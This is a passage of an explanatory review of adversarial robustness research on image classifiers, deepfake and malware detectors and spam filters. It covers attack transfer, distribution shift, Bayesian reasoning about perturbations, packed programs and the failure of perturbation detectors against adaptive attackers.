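Protection can be uneven even among attacks that obey the same limit. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five detectors of faked faces to resist three attacks, all with an ℓ∞ limit of 9/255. One was the fast gradient sign method, one took many small steps, and one also exploited patterns in the image's frequencies.

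Detectors trained on the fast method's images mislabelled at most 1.4% of new images made the same way, but between 8% and 72% of images made with the many-step method, depending on the detector. The third attack succeeded 30% to 36% of the time against detectors trained on the other two, compared with 72% to 100% against detectors with no adversarial training and an average of 1.1% against detectors trained on all three.

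These figures probably make the defence look stronger than it is. Serrano and colleagues computed the test attacks on the original detectors, so an attacker who could compute new ones on a retrained detector might succeed more often. They also made the training perturbations in advance and did not recompute them as the model changed.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested robustness on a much larger scale, with 706 models. They trained most of these themselves and took 187 from other researchers. The models had mainly learned to resist ℓ∞ or ℓ2 perturbations of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues then tried six unfamiliar attacks:

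- Two were norm-bounded, with a larger limit or a different norm.
- Two used a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look as the limit.
- One changed the colours.
- One displaced pixels slightly.

Average robustness, the share of attacked images labelled correctly, fell by 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models trained with an ℓ∞ limit, 42 points for CIFAR-10 models trained with an ℓ2 limit, and 22 points for the ImageNet models.

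They also measured how well a straight line could predict a model's robustness to each new attack from its robustness to the familiar one, using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 if the line is no help. R² was above 0.7 for the norm-bounded attacks, and the colour attack was also fairly predictable. For ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10, R² was close to 0 for displaced pixels and for one of the attacks based on visual difference, so ℓ∞ robustness was almost no help in predicting robustness to either.

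Training on several attacks at once gives broader protection, but at a price. The table shows results for CIFAR-10.

| Training | No attack | Familiar ℓ∞ attack | Two other norm-bounded attacks | Four other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attack only | 83% | 49% | 46% | 19% |
| Four attacks, minimising the average loss | 87% | 40% | 42% | 25% |
| Four attacks, minimising the largest loss | 84% | 26% | 30% | 30% |
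| Visual-difference limit plus a method for unforeseen attacks | 73% | 29% | 34% | 55% |

No method does best in every column. The last column only partly tests unfamiliar attacks, because the four training attacks used in the second and third rows included colour changes and displaced pixels, and the method in the last row trained with the same kind of perturbation limit as two of the test attacks. The first row comes from a smaller network, so small differences between it and the other rows mean little.

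### When pixel training backfires

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, found that training classifiers against pixel changes made them less robust to coarse changes, such as changes to an object's shape or position. They made their changes inside an image generator, which builds a picture in stages. Altering the early stages affects shapes and layout, and altering the late stages affects edges and textures.

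For each picture, the researchers gradually increased the allowed change until the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong label, such as "goldfish" for a volcano. Five people judged whether the picture still showed the original object. The table gives the average size of change needed, so a higher number means a more robust classifier. Sizes are comparable only within a column.

| Classifier | Fine changes | Coarse changes | Changes at any stage |
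|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 7.4 | 89 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 changes | 141 | 33 | 36 |
| ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ changes | 102 | 29 | 35 |
| EfficientNet-B4, without adversarial training | 24 | 97 | 36 |

Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary classifiers rely mainly on fine detail such as texture, and that pixel training makes them ignore this detail and depend more on coarse features, which can also be misleading. The pixel-trained models were also less accurate on unaltered ImageNet pictures (58% and 55%, against 76% for the ordinary ResNet-50), which may account for some of the loss. On the simpler MNIST digits, pixel training neither helped nor harmed resistance to coarse changes.

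As the last column shows, the trained ResNet-50s are still harder to fool than the ordinary one when an attacker can change anything. The weakness matters more when fine changes don't reach the classifier, for example because a camera blurs them. Results were also mixed in Stimberg and colleagues' benchmark of visible obfuscations, where ℓ∞ training helped against some and hurt against others.

### Robustness in new environments

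Li and colleagues also kept the attack the same and changed the images. They tested 23 shifts, made up of eight alternative photograph collections and 15 kinds of accidental corruption. Average robustness fell by 18 points for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, 20 for the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models and 27 for the ImageNet models. For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, fog reduced robustness by 30 points and altered contrast by 32.

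For most shifts, robustness on the original data predicted robustness on the new data very well (R² above 0.9). According to Li and colleagues, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) had seen such a relationship for only three shifts, using 39 models, in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models.

The prediction was weaker for noise, fog, contrast and two of the alternative collections. For these shifts, it weakened further when Li and colleagues left out the worst models, so it is least reliable for the better models, which an operator is most likely to consider. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy had no clear relationship with robustness on shifted data, so it could not be used instead.

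The table gives the robustness of five CIFAR-10 models, labelled by training method. The final ranking averages the results on shifted data and unfamiliar attacks.

| Method | Original test | Shifted data | Unfamiliar attacks | Original rank | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 1 | 2 |
| AS | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 2 | 1 |
| HAT | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 22 | 57 |
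| HE | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 70 | 3 |
| FBF | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% | 111 | 112 |

BDM loses about 31 points between the original test and the average of the other two, while FBF loses 18. But both keep just under 60% of their original robustness, so BDM loses more mainly because it started higher. HAT drops in the ranking partly because it lost 46 points to random noise, against an average of 9. HE rises because it resists unfamiliar attacks unusually well.

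Li and colleagues extended the lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness on the original data. They predicted that it would reach only 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 data under the ℓ∞ attack, and 43% on shifted ImageNet data. These are long extrapolations, since the best CIFAR-10 model in the table is at 71% on the original data. A new training method could also beat the trend. The slopes are more useful to an operator today. For example, 10 extra points of robustness on the original ImageNet data brought only about 1 extra point in fog.

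Robustness to accidental corruption does not carry over to adversarial attacks either. CARD-Deck, the top method in a ranking for accidental corruption, had 84% accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 data without an attack and less than 1% under attack.

Serrano and colleagues' detectors did even worse in a new environment, when they were trained on one collection of real and fake faces and tested on attacked pictures from another. The table gives the attacks' average success rates. "Same" means the attacker computed the perturbation on a detector with the same architecture (network layout) as the target.

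| Training | Original collection, same | Original collection, different | New collection, same | New collection, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 53% | 56% |
| Many-step attack | 20% | 34% | 58% | 60% |
| Frequency attack | 29% | 44% | 48% | 52% |
| All three attacks | 1% | 20% | 59% | 61% |
| All three, computed on all five detectors | 5% | 6% | 57% | 57% |

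On the new collection, most kinds of adversarial training made the detectors slightly more vulnerable to attack, but slightly better at telling real faces from fake ones when there was no attack.

The success rates for the new collection count every attacked image that the detector got wrong, including any it would have got wrong without the attack. The detectors were already much less accurate on this collection, so the 53% in the first row may include many ordinary errors, although these can't explain why the rate rose after training.

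### When adversarial training and distribution shift conflict

A classifier may fail in a new environment because it relied on a clue that no longer works, such as the background in the Waterbirds images. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang and colleagues work out when adversarial training makes this problem worse.

Their model describes each input by two features. The core feature (the bird) always agrees with the label, while the background agrees with it in a share ζ of the training data but only half of the test data. Each feature varies randomly around one of two centres, and is easier to use when the centres are far apart relative to that variation. The researchers train a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the features, use it to perturb the training data, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data.

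They prove that the best second classifier satisfies

c = tanh(½ ln(ζ / (1 − ζ)) − φ(c))

where c measures how heavily the classifier weights the background relative to the core feature. The function tanh keeps c between −1 and 1, and φ (phi) depends on the perturbation and on how easy each feature is to use. If the background agrees with the label half the time, the logarithm is zero, and without a perturbation so is c. The more often the background agrees with the label, the larger the logarithm, which pushes c up.

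The two goals conflict when the background is easier to use than the core feature and nearly always matches the label in training. Training with either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations can then reduce accuracy on the balanced test data. Training with ℓ∞ perturbations can increase that accuracy when the background matches the label less often, or when the core feature is easier to use than the background.

The ℓ∞ result arises partly because the perturbation moves both features by the same amount. Suppose the easier feature has centres at 2 and −2, the harder one has centres at 1 and −1, and ε is 0.1. The perturbation removes 5% of the easier feature's distance from zero and 10% of the harder one's, so the second classifier tends to rely more on the easier feature. With ζ at 95% and a standard deviation of 1 for both features, accuracy on balanced data falls from 63% to 58% if the background is the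 easier feature, and rises from 96.4% to 96.5% if the bird is.

Experiments on artificial data matched the theory, including those that used standard adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbations at every step. The experiments did not include real photographs, where it is hard to measure how easily a classifier can use each feature. An operator therefore can't yet use the theorem to predict whether adversarial training will help at a new site.

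### Do attacks carry over between models?

Attackers face a similar problem when they can't see the target model and have to develop their attacks on another. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) tested how well these attacks transfer when the two models differ in the source of their training data, their architecture or their class balance.

They collected pictures from Google and Bing for three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task and source, they trained three architectures with four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80, giving 72 models. They ran 12,960 tests on these models, using seven computed attacks and six simple edits, such as blurring or adding a black box. The changes could be quite visible.

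Architecture mattered most. The computed attacks worked much better when the two models shared an architecture, even if their data or class balance differed, and were often almost useless when the architectures were different. The task also mattered. Attacks carried over poorly between the bicycle models, which were almost perfect on unaltered pictures, and much better between the models that classified pictures of men and women, which were less accurate.

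Pictures from the class that was rarer in the target's training data were easier to disguise. In Alecci and colleagues' results for men and women, the strongest attack easily made pictures from the rarer class look like the common one when the training data was split 20/80, but the reverse was very difficult. This could help people who post banned pictures if a platform's training data contains far more permitted ones.

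The evidence on data sources is weaker. Alecci and colleagues conclude that the source matters, but their main comparison is between attacks from Bing-trained models on Google-trained models and attacks in the reverse direction. The attacker and target use different sources in both cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much less effective attacks are when the sources differ.

The simple edits beat the computed attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the task, and most often when the practice model and the target had different architectures. Blurring a picture requires no practice model, so the attacker doesn't need to match the target's architecture. However, the tasks were much simpler than content moderation or malware detection, and each had only two classes.

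### What a robustness score says about another context

An upper bound on a classifier's accuracy under attack still holds on the same inputs when attackers can do everything they could in the test and more. If a classifier correctly labels at most 60% of a set of images under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, it can't exceed 60% on those images under a limit of 12/255, because the attacker can still make every change that the smaller limit allowed. The 60% figure doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy in any other setting.

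Other inferences are predictions based on how similar models have behaved. If two adversarially trained models differ clearly in robustness to one norm-bounded attack, the more robust one will probably also do better under another norm or on moderately different photographs, though both models' scores will probably fall. A higher score against the original attack is not a good reason to expect better resistance to displaced pixels or a change of shape, and it predicts performance in fog poorly.

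A failed attack computed on a practice model is weaker evidence of robustness than one computed on the classifier itself. The attack may have failed only because the practice model had the wrong architecture, and the next attacker may choose one that works.

An operator moving to a new site may have plenty of images but no labels. Li and colleagues found that the rate at which two robust models agree on attacked images from new data is also linearly related to their agreement rate on old data, with R² of 0.99 for one alternative collection and 0.95 for one kind of noise. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the operator could use it to estimate robustness at the new site. Li and colleagues checked only those two shifts, and the estimate applies only to the attack used in the test.

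## When does a perturbation reveal the class of an input?

A perturbation is strong evidence of a class if it is much more common in that class than elsewhere. How likely the input is to belong to the class also depends on how common the class is. Bayes' rule combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that an input belongs to the class before anyone looks for a perturbation, and the posterior odds are the odds after someone finds one. A 1% chance corresponds to odds of 1 to 99.

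Suppose 1% of the messages on an email service are spam. Spammers disguise words in 30% of these, for example by writing "fr33" for "free", and 0.3% of other messages contain such spellings. The likelihood ratio is 30 / 0.3 = 100, so the posterior odds of spam are 100 to 99, and a disguised message has about a 50% chance of being spam. Now suppose a forum has the same share of spam, disguised at the same rate, but 10% of ordinary posts also use such spellings because members enjoy them. The likelihood ratio is then 30 / 10 = 3, and a disguised post has about a 3% chance of being spam.

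| Per 100,000 messages | Email service | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Spam with disguised spelling | 300 | 300 |
| Other messages with disguised spelling | 297 | 9,900 |
| Likelihood ratio | 100 | 3 |
| Chance that a disguised message is spam | 50% | 3% |

An email with the same disguise would have a 92% chance of being spam if 10% of the email were spam, and a 9% chance if 0.1% were. The absence of a disguise is much weaker evidence. It lowers the chance of spam on the email service from 1% to 0.7%, because most spam there isn't disguised either.

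The type of perturbation can reveal an input's class even when the presence of a perturbation does not. Suppose some spammers put invisible characters inside words and the rest replace letters with digits. Forum members also replace letters with digits for fun, but they have no reason to use invisible characters, so invisible characters suggest spam.

| Disguise | Share of spam | Share of other email | Share of other forum posts | Chance of spam, email | Chance of spam, forum |
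|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits for letters | 25% | 0.29% | 9.99% | 47% | 2.5% |
| Invisible characters | 5% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 83% | 83% |

### Disguised words in spam filters

A naive Bayes spam filter applies this rule to every word. If it treats "fr33" as a separate word from "free", the disguise can give the filter much stronger evidence of spam than the original word would. Suppose "free" appears in 20% of spam and 5% of other mail, a ratio of 4, while "fr33" appears in 2% of spam and 0.01% of other mail, a ratio of 200.

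This works only for spellings that the filter has encountered often enough to score, and Le and colleagues' collection suggests that it would miss many. Most of the altered spellings in the collection were variants of inoffensive words, so an odd spelling alone is probably weak evidence on social media, though an odd spelling of a word the platform bans is likely to be stronger evidence.

The evidence can also come from the whole message. For example, Dalvi and colleagues' improved filter checked for the easiest disguises of common spam.

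### Packed programs

Packing, which compresses or encrypts a program until it runs, is much weaker evidence of malware than its reputation suggests. Legitimate software is also commonly packed to protect its code and prevent licence abuse.

*When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examined files that a security company had analysed for customers around the world over three years. Of these, 75% of the malicious files and up to 50% of the harmless ones were packed, and both figures are lower bounds. At those rates, malicious files are 1.5 times as likely to be packed as harmless ones. The paper also cites an earlier study of 3 million downloads that found known packers in 58% of malicious files and 54% of harmless ones, a ratio of 1.07. If 1% of files are malicious, finding that a file is packed raises the chance that it is malicious to about 1.5% on the first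 set of figures and 1.1% on the second.

The choice of packer may be more informative. More than half of the 69 packers in the earlier study appeared in both malicious and benign software, but a few appeared only in malware. Packers are also easy to tell apart. Aghakhani and colleagues packed programs with nine packers and trained a classifier to identify the packer used. It achieved 99.99% precision and recall for each one. *Identifying Malware Packers through Multilayer Feature Engineering in Static Analysis* addresses the same task, using features that include an image of the file and its entropy, a measure of how random its contents look.

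This ease of recognition is a problem if the training data links packers to the wrong class. In one experiment, researchers trained a malware classifier on harmless programs from four packers and malicious programs from the other five. When they swapped the packers, accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.6%, depending on which packers were in each group, because the classifier had learned to recognise the packer rather than the program inside.

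Commercial products had a similar weakness. In February 2019 the researchers submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious programs for each packer to VirusTotal, a site that runs files through many antivirus products. They looked at six products that use machine learning and don't run the file. For Themida, a packer that legitimate companies use, the six products flagged 68% to 86% of the harmless programs and 66% to 86% of the malicious ones.

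The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the share of malicious files flagged divided by the share of harmless files flagged. For every product and packer in the test, this ratio was between 0.98 and 1.03, so an alarm on a packed file gave almost no evidence of whether the file was malicious. The researchers packed these files themselves, so the error rates may differ for files that companies pack. The products have also presumably changed since 2019.

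Better training data recovers some of the missing evidence, since most packers leave parts of the original file readable. A classifier trained only on packed programs, with the same packers in both classes, flagged 89% of malicious programs and 12% of harmless ones, a ratio of about 7. But the evidence often didn't carry over to packers missing from the training data. A classifier trained without the packer kkrunchy flagged 83% of the harmless programs packed with it.

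They also wrote a packer that encrypts the whole program. After they removed file size and entropy from the features and balanced the data, accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. When a program is packed this way, a detector that doesn't run it has little information besides the packing itself.

### Identifying the attacker's method

Computed perturbations also carry traces of the method that produced them. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples*, tried to tell three methods apart:

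- Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the many-step gradient method from earlier.
- Carlini and Wagner's method (C&W) searches for a very small change that still produces the wrong label.
- DeepFool moves the image step by step towards the nearest point where the label changes.

Their system has two parts. The first is a network that estimates the perturbation in an image. They trained it on pairs of altered and original images, with the difference between the two as the target, or zero for an unaltered image. The second is a classifier that receives only the estimated perturbation and identifies the method. Dong and colleagues report that it distinguished the three methods, even when the attacker had computed the perturbations on a different network from the one used in training.

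A related experiment shows how different the traces are. The researchers trained a detector on perturbations from one method, then tested whether it could tell altered images from unaltered ones when the attacker used another method. Half of the test images were unaltered, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table gives the results for small photographs perturbed to fool a ResNet-50.

| Method in training | PGD in test | C&W in test | DeepFool in test |
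|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.5% |
| C&W | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| DeepFool | 50.0% | 50.3% | 89.9% |

The detector trained on PGD also detected C&W, but the one trained on C&W did not detect PGD. An operator therefore can't assume that a detector trained on one computed attack will detect others.

A platform that recognised a PGD perturbation would learn that somebody had run an attack program on the picture, but not what the picture shows. Hardly any ordinary user runs such a program, so the perturbation would be very strong evidence of a deliberate attack. To recover the class, Dong and colleagues subtracted the estimated perturbation and classified the result. On ImageNet photographs, one network's accuracy was 67% on the originals, 6% on the attacked versions and 54% after the subtraction.

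The test of method identification covered only three known methods. A classifier that can name only those three would have to label a fourth method as one of them, so identifying the method is safest when the operator already knows which tools attackers use.

### When the perturbation is the class

Steganography hides a message inside an ordinary file, for instance by changing the last binary digit of some pixel values. Steganalysis means deciding whether a file contains such a message. The perturbation defines the class here, so any picture with such a perturbation belongs to the class, whatever the picture shows.

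Detecting the perturbation is the uncertain step, because the changes are tiny and every photograph contains noise. Bayes' rule therefore applies to the detector's alarm rather than to the perturbation itself. Suppose a detector flags 95% of pictures with a hidden message and 5% of pictures without one, a likelihood ratio of 19. If one picture in 10,000 has a message, a flagged picture has about a 0.2% chance of containing one.

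The same arithmetic applies to detectors of adversarial perturbations. In a comparison on ImageNet photographs, half of them altered, Dong and colleagues' detector was right about 99.97% of the time. If its error rate were 0.03% for both altered and unaltered images, and one image in 10,000 were altered, only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

Researchers have borrowed techniques from steganalysis to find adversarial perturbations, since both tasks involve looking for small changes in pixel values. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) considered this approach unsatisfactory for small regions of a picture, such as a single road sign, so they looked at the rest of the scene instead.

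### Objects that don't fit the scene

A stop sign usually stands near a stop line, a crossing or a street name. If a perturbation makes an object detector report the sign as a speed-limit sign, the label doesn't match the surroundings. This mismatch is evidence of an attack even if the perturbation is too faint to find.

The system in *Connecting the Dots* works with a detector that first proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies each one. It checks a region in three steps:

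1. A network combines the region's own features with information from every other region and from the scene as a whole. It records how much the surroundings changed its description of the region, and this record and the region's features together form a context profile.
2. The system selects an autoencoder for the label that the detector gave the region. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The researchers trained one for each class on profiles from unaltered pictures.
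3. If the reconstruction error is above a threshold, the system flags the region. A stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign should produce a large error because the speed-limit autoencoder has rarely seen such surroundings.

The system needs no perturbed examples for training. The researchers tested it on two large photograph collections against attacks that changed an object's label, hid an object or made one appear. Each attack had a digital version and a version with simulated stickers. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random perturbed region gets a higher error than a random clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The system scored between 0.87 and 0.99, compared with 0.54 to 0.78 for a method that ignores the scene.

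Some of this improvement does not depend on comparing objects with each other. The system scored between 0.81 and 0.98 using only the features of each region. Those features include some information about the region's surroundings, because the detector's deeper layers respond to a large part of the picture.

A separate test used 1,000 perturbed stop signs that the detector had misclassified. The first two columns below show the researchers' results, and the other two are calculated from them using Bayes' rule, assuming that one region in 10,000 is perturbed.

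| Clean regions flagged | Perturbed stop signs flagged | Likelihood ratio | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54% | 540 | 5.1% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 134 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 74% | 74 | 0.7% |
| 5% | 89% | 18 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 93% | 9 | 0.1% |

A stricter threshold makes each alarm stronger evidence but misses more signs. Even at the strictest setting, about 19 in 20 alarms would be false, so a car that braked at each one would brake far too often. A car could reasonably respond to an alarm by checking the sign again in the next few frames.

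Real objects can also be out of place. A road worker may carry a stop sign, and a lorry may transport a stack of them. How often this happens depends on the deployment, so a false-alarm rate measured on a photograph collection may not apply to a camera beside a roadworks depot. The perturbation can also make the system flag the wrong object. In one picture, it flagged a person because the horse next to them was misclassified, although this was reportedly rare.

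### Do perturbations contain real evidence of the target class?

A perturbation that makes a network label a dog as a cat looks like noise to a person. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that such a perturbation often contains patterns that are more common in pictures of cats.

They define a feature f as any number computed from a picture, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = 1 for cats and y = −1 for dogs, a feature is useful if

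the average of y × f(x) is above zero

It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has picked the worst permitted perturbation for each picture:

the average of the smallest possible y × f(x + δ) is above zero

Suppose a faint texture averages 0.2 in cats and −0.2 in dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5. The texture helps classify ordinary pictures, but under attack its average in cats falls to −0.3, so it points to the wrong class. An ear-shape feature that averages 1 in cats and −1 in dogs would still point to the right class after the same shift. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using both features.

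To test whether perturbations contain such non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to a person:

1. They took each training picture and chose a target class for it.
2. They perturbed the picture slightly so that an ordinary network gave it the target label.
3. They stored the perturbed picture under the target label, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat".
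4. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

One version of the training set used target classes chosen at random, so the visible content was almost no help in predicting the label. The other used a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat, so a network that relied on the visible content would learn the wrong rule and do badly on the test.

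| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The new networks had therefore learned something from the perturbations that also helped them classify ordinary pictures. Among unaltered pictures, the patterns are more common in the target class than in other classes (a likelihood ratio above 1). The attacker adds them to a picture from another class, so in an attacked picture they reveal the label the attacker wanted.

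This could also explain why attacks transfer, since networks trained on similar data are likely to use similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule set. The more an architecture learned from it, the more often the original network's adversarial examples fooled that architecture.

### The debate over bugs and features

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that not every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran built some that don't transfer to other networks and from which a new network can't learn to classify ordinary pictures. Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the accuracy in the random-target experiment could come from robust features that the perturbations had slightly altered. The fixed-rule experiment is less open to Goh's objection, because the robust features there point to the wrong label.

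In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether the patterns are informative in general. They built training sets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained models on them with several methods, including some that learn from unlabelled pictures. They measured how much of the accuracy achieved by training on ordinary pictures each set preserved. These are the results for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs.

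| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with labels | 88% | 65% |
| Learning to restore noisy pictures | 86% | 14% |
| Learning to match altered copies of the same picture | 78% | 7% |

The conclusion that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training is based on features extracted from networks trained with labels, so the test favours training with labels. The result limits the claim that the patterns capture what a cat looks like, but it does not change the 2019 accuracy figures. The shortcuts still matter for most deployed filters, because those are trained with labels.

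Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measure how many adversarial examples use features of the data and how many exploit a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug. For each network they attack, they train four more with the same design and data but different random starting values. A perturbation that also changes the output of these four probably uses features of the data, while one that hardly affects them is a bug. Their score is the change in the four networks' combined output, divided by the typical difference between unaltered pictures of the two classes.

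The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures that scored below 0.1, so that the four networks barely reacted.

| ℓ∞ limit | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64% | – |
| 3/255 | 40% | – |
| 5/255 | 15% | 43% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 16/255 | – | 25% |
| 32/255 | – | 4% |

Both sides of the debate are therefore right about some perturbations. Most of the faintest ones are bugs, and most larger ones contain features of the target class. The cut-off of 0.1 is a matter of choice, and Crawford and colleagues accept that the two kinds probably form a continuum.

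Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes also affect the two kinds of adversarial example differently. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95% of the time after these edits, while examples built not to transfer returned to the correct label 86% of the time. A label that changes after a small crop is therefore a possible sign of a bug, but a stable label doesn't show that a picture is unaltered.

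### What false alarms cost people who alter inputs innocently

People blur a child's face, cover a licence plate, use asterisks when quoting an insult, or pack software they want to sell. A filter that treats any alteration as a sign of wrongdoing penalises them, much as prompt injection detectors block harmless text that resembles an attack.

The operator can decide when the evidence is strong enough by comparing the costs of the two errors. Blocking a message is worthwhile if

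posterior odds > cost of blocking a harmless message / cost of delivering a harmful one

If blocking a legitimate email is ten times as bad as delivering spam, the filter should block a message only when the odds of spam are above 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. The disguised message on the email service has a 50% chance of being spam, so the filter should deliver it unless other evidence raises the odds enough. If the two errors were equally bad, the filter should block it, though only just.

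An average false-alarm rate doesn't show whether the false alarms are concentrated among a few senders. On the email service, 0.3% of ordinary messages contain disguised spellings. These could all come from 2% of senders who write that way in 15% of their messages. If the filter blocked every disguised message, those people would lose 15% of their mail and everyone else would lose none. If spam is as common and as often disguised among this group's messages as elsewhere, the likelihood ratio for the group is 30 / 15 = 2, and a disguised message has only a 2% chance of being spam.

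False alarms can also damage later classifiers, because researchers often label training data by counting how many antivirus products flag a file. When Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 harmless Windows 10 programs with Themida, more than ten products flagged 564 of them. A detector trained on such labels would learn to flag packed software, and its results could then be used to label training data for other detectors. Users who see too many warnings may also start to ignore the correct ones.

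Often the operator can treat the perturbation as a reason to examine the input more closely rather than as proof of its class. A text filter can restore the usual spelling and classify the result, and a malware scanner can run a packed program in isolation and watch what it does. Aghakhani and colleagues recommend combining such a test with an examination of the file, although some malware behaves differently when it detects testing. The extra checks take time and computing power, but they give a software company's packed product a chance of passing the scan.

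## What happens when attackers know that perturbations are being looked for?

Perturbation detectors work best against attackers who don't know about them. An attacker who knows about a detector can stop making perturbations or look for ones it misses.

### Who moves first?

If an attacker settles on a method before the defender builds a detector, the method produces a fixed distribution of inputs. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender can then collect samples from that distribution and train a new model on them.

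Training a classifier on perturbed inputs can work even when the perturbation method is partly random. *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (2026) tests this with the usual roles reversed. A snooper uses the classifier to identify smart-home devices from their internet traffic, and the defence disguises the traffic to protect the owner's privacy. Training on disguised traffic raised the classifier's average F1 score from 0.80 to 0.93 on one dataset and by about 0.10 on two others. On the first dataset, the score stayed at 0.93 when the defence made new random choices under the same disguise policy, because the classifier had learned the policy.

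An attacker who sees the finished detector can compute perturbations against it. The distribution of attacks then depends on the detector and can change whenever the defender changes it, so samples of old attacks may provide little information about new ones.

A reactive defender responds to attacks that have already happened, while a proactive defender tries to anticipate them. *Wild Patterns* (2017) gives image spam as an example of reactive defence. After spammers began sending adverts as images, researchers trained classifiers on simple visual features to catch them. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes reactive defence as an endless cycle that leaves the system open to each new attack. It recommends modelling the attacker's goals and abilities and simulating attacks in advance.

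Reactive defence is not always worse than proactive defence. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proves that a reactive defender who learns from all past attacks and doesn't overreact to the latest one can compete with the best fixed proactive defence.

### When spammers stop disguising words

On the email service from the previous section, 1% of messages are spam. Spammers disguised words in 30% of their messages, and a message with disguised words had a 50% chance of being spam. Suppose spammers learn that the filter looks for disguised words and start using them in only 1% of their messages. Other people still disguise words in 0.3% of theirs, so the likelihood ratio falls from 100 to about 3, and a message with disguised words now has only a 3% chance of being spam.

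The filter may still perform better, because plainly spelled spam is easier to recognise. Suppose the filter catches 90% of plain spam but only 40% of disguised spam, and the operator then adds a slower check that examines every disguised message and never makes a mistake.

| Share of spam with disguises | Slower check? | Spam caught, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 750 |
| 30% | Yes | 930 |
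| 1% | Yes | 901 |
| 1% | No | 895 |

After the spammers adapt, the check examines 307 of every 100,000 messages and finds only 10 that are spam, 6 of which the filter would have missed. But if the operator removes the check, spammers have a reason to disguise words again, and the number of spam messages caught eventually falls back to 750. Most of the check's value comes from deterring disguises, and the current likelihood ratio doesn't measure that deterrence.

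The filter catches more spam only if spammers return to plain spelling. If they move their adverts into pictures instead, it may catch less than before.

### Ten detectors that failed

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) took ten detectors of computed image perturbations from seven recent papers and tested them. They considered three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. The second knows how the defender trained the detector and practises on a copy. The third knows all of the detector's parameters.

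To imitate the attacker with full knowledge, they searched for small changes that fooled the classifier without triggering the detector. This defeated all ten detectors. The table gives results for three of them, and its last column compares the average ℓ2 size of the changes with the size needed without a detector.

| Detector | Simple attacks | Stronger attack that ignores the detector | Attack aimed at the detector |
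|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to recognise perturbed digits | Nearly 100% caught | 98.5% caught | All get through, with changes 10% larger |
| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers, on photographs | 99% caught | 81% caught, with 28% false alarms | Detector defeated, with changes 34% larger |
| Check for answers that vary when random parts of the network are switched off, on digits | 96% caught | 75% caught | 98% get through, with changes 80% larger |

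Carlini and Wagner consider the random check the only one of the ten detectors that they did not completely break. On photographs, it forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger, though people still couldn't see them. Their first attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples, and a researcher who had stopped there would have reported a fairly successful defence.

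Attackers did not always need full knowledge. An attacker who practised on a copy trained with different data succeeded 98% of the time against the network trained on perturbed digits.

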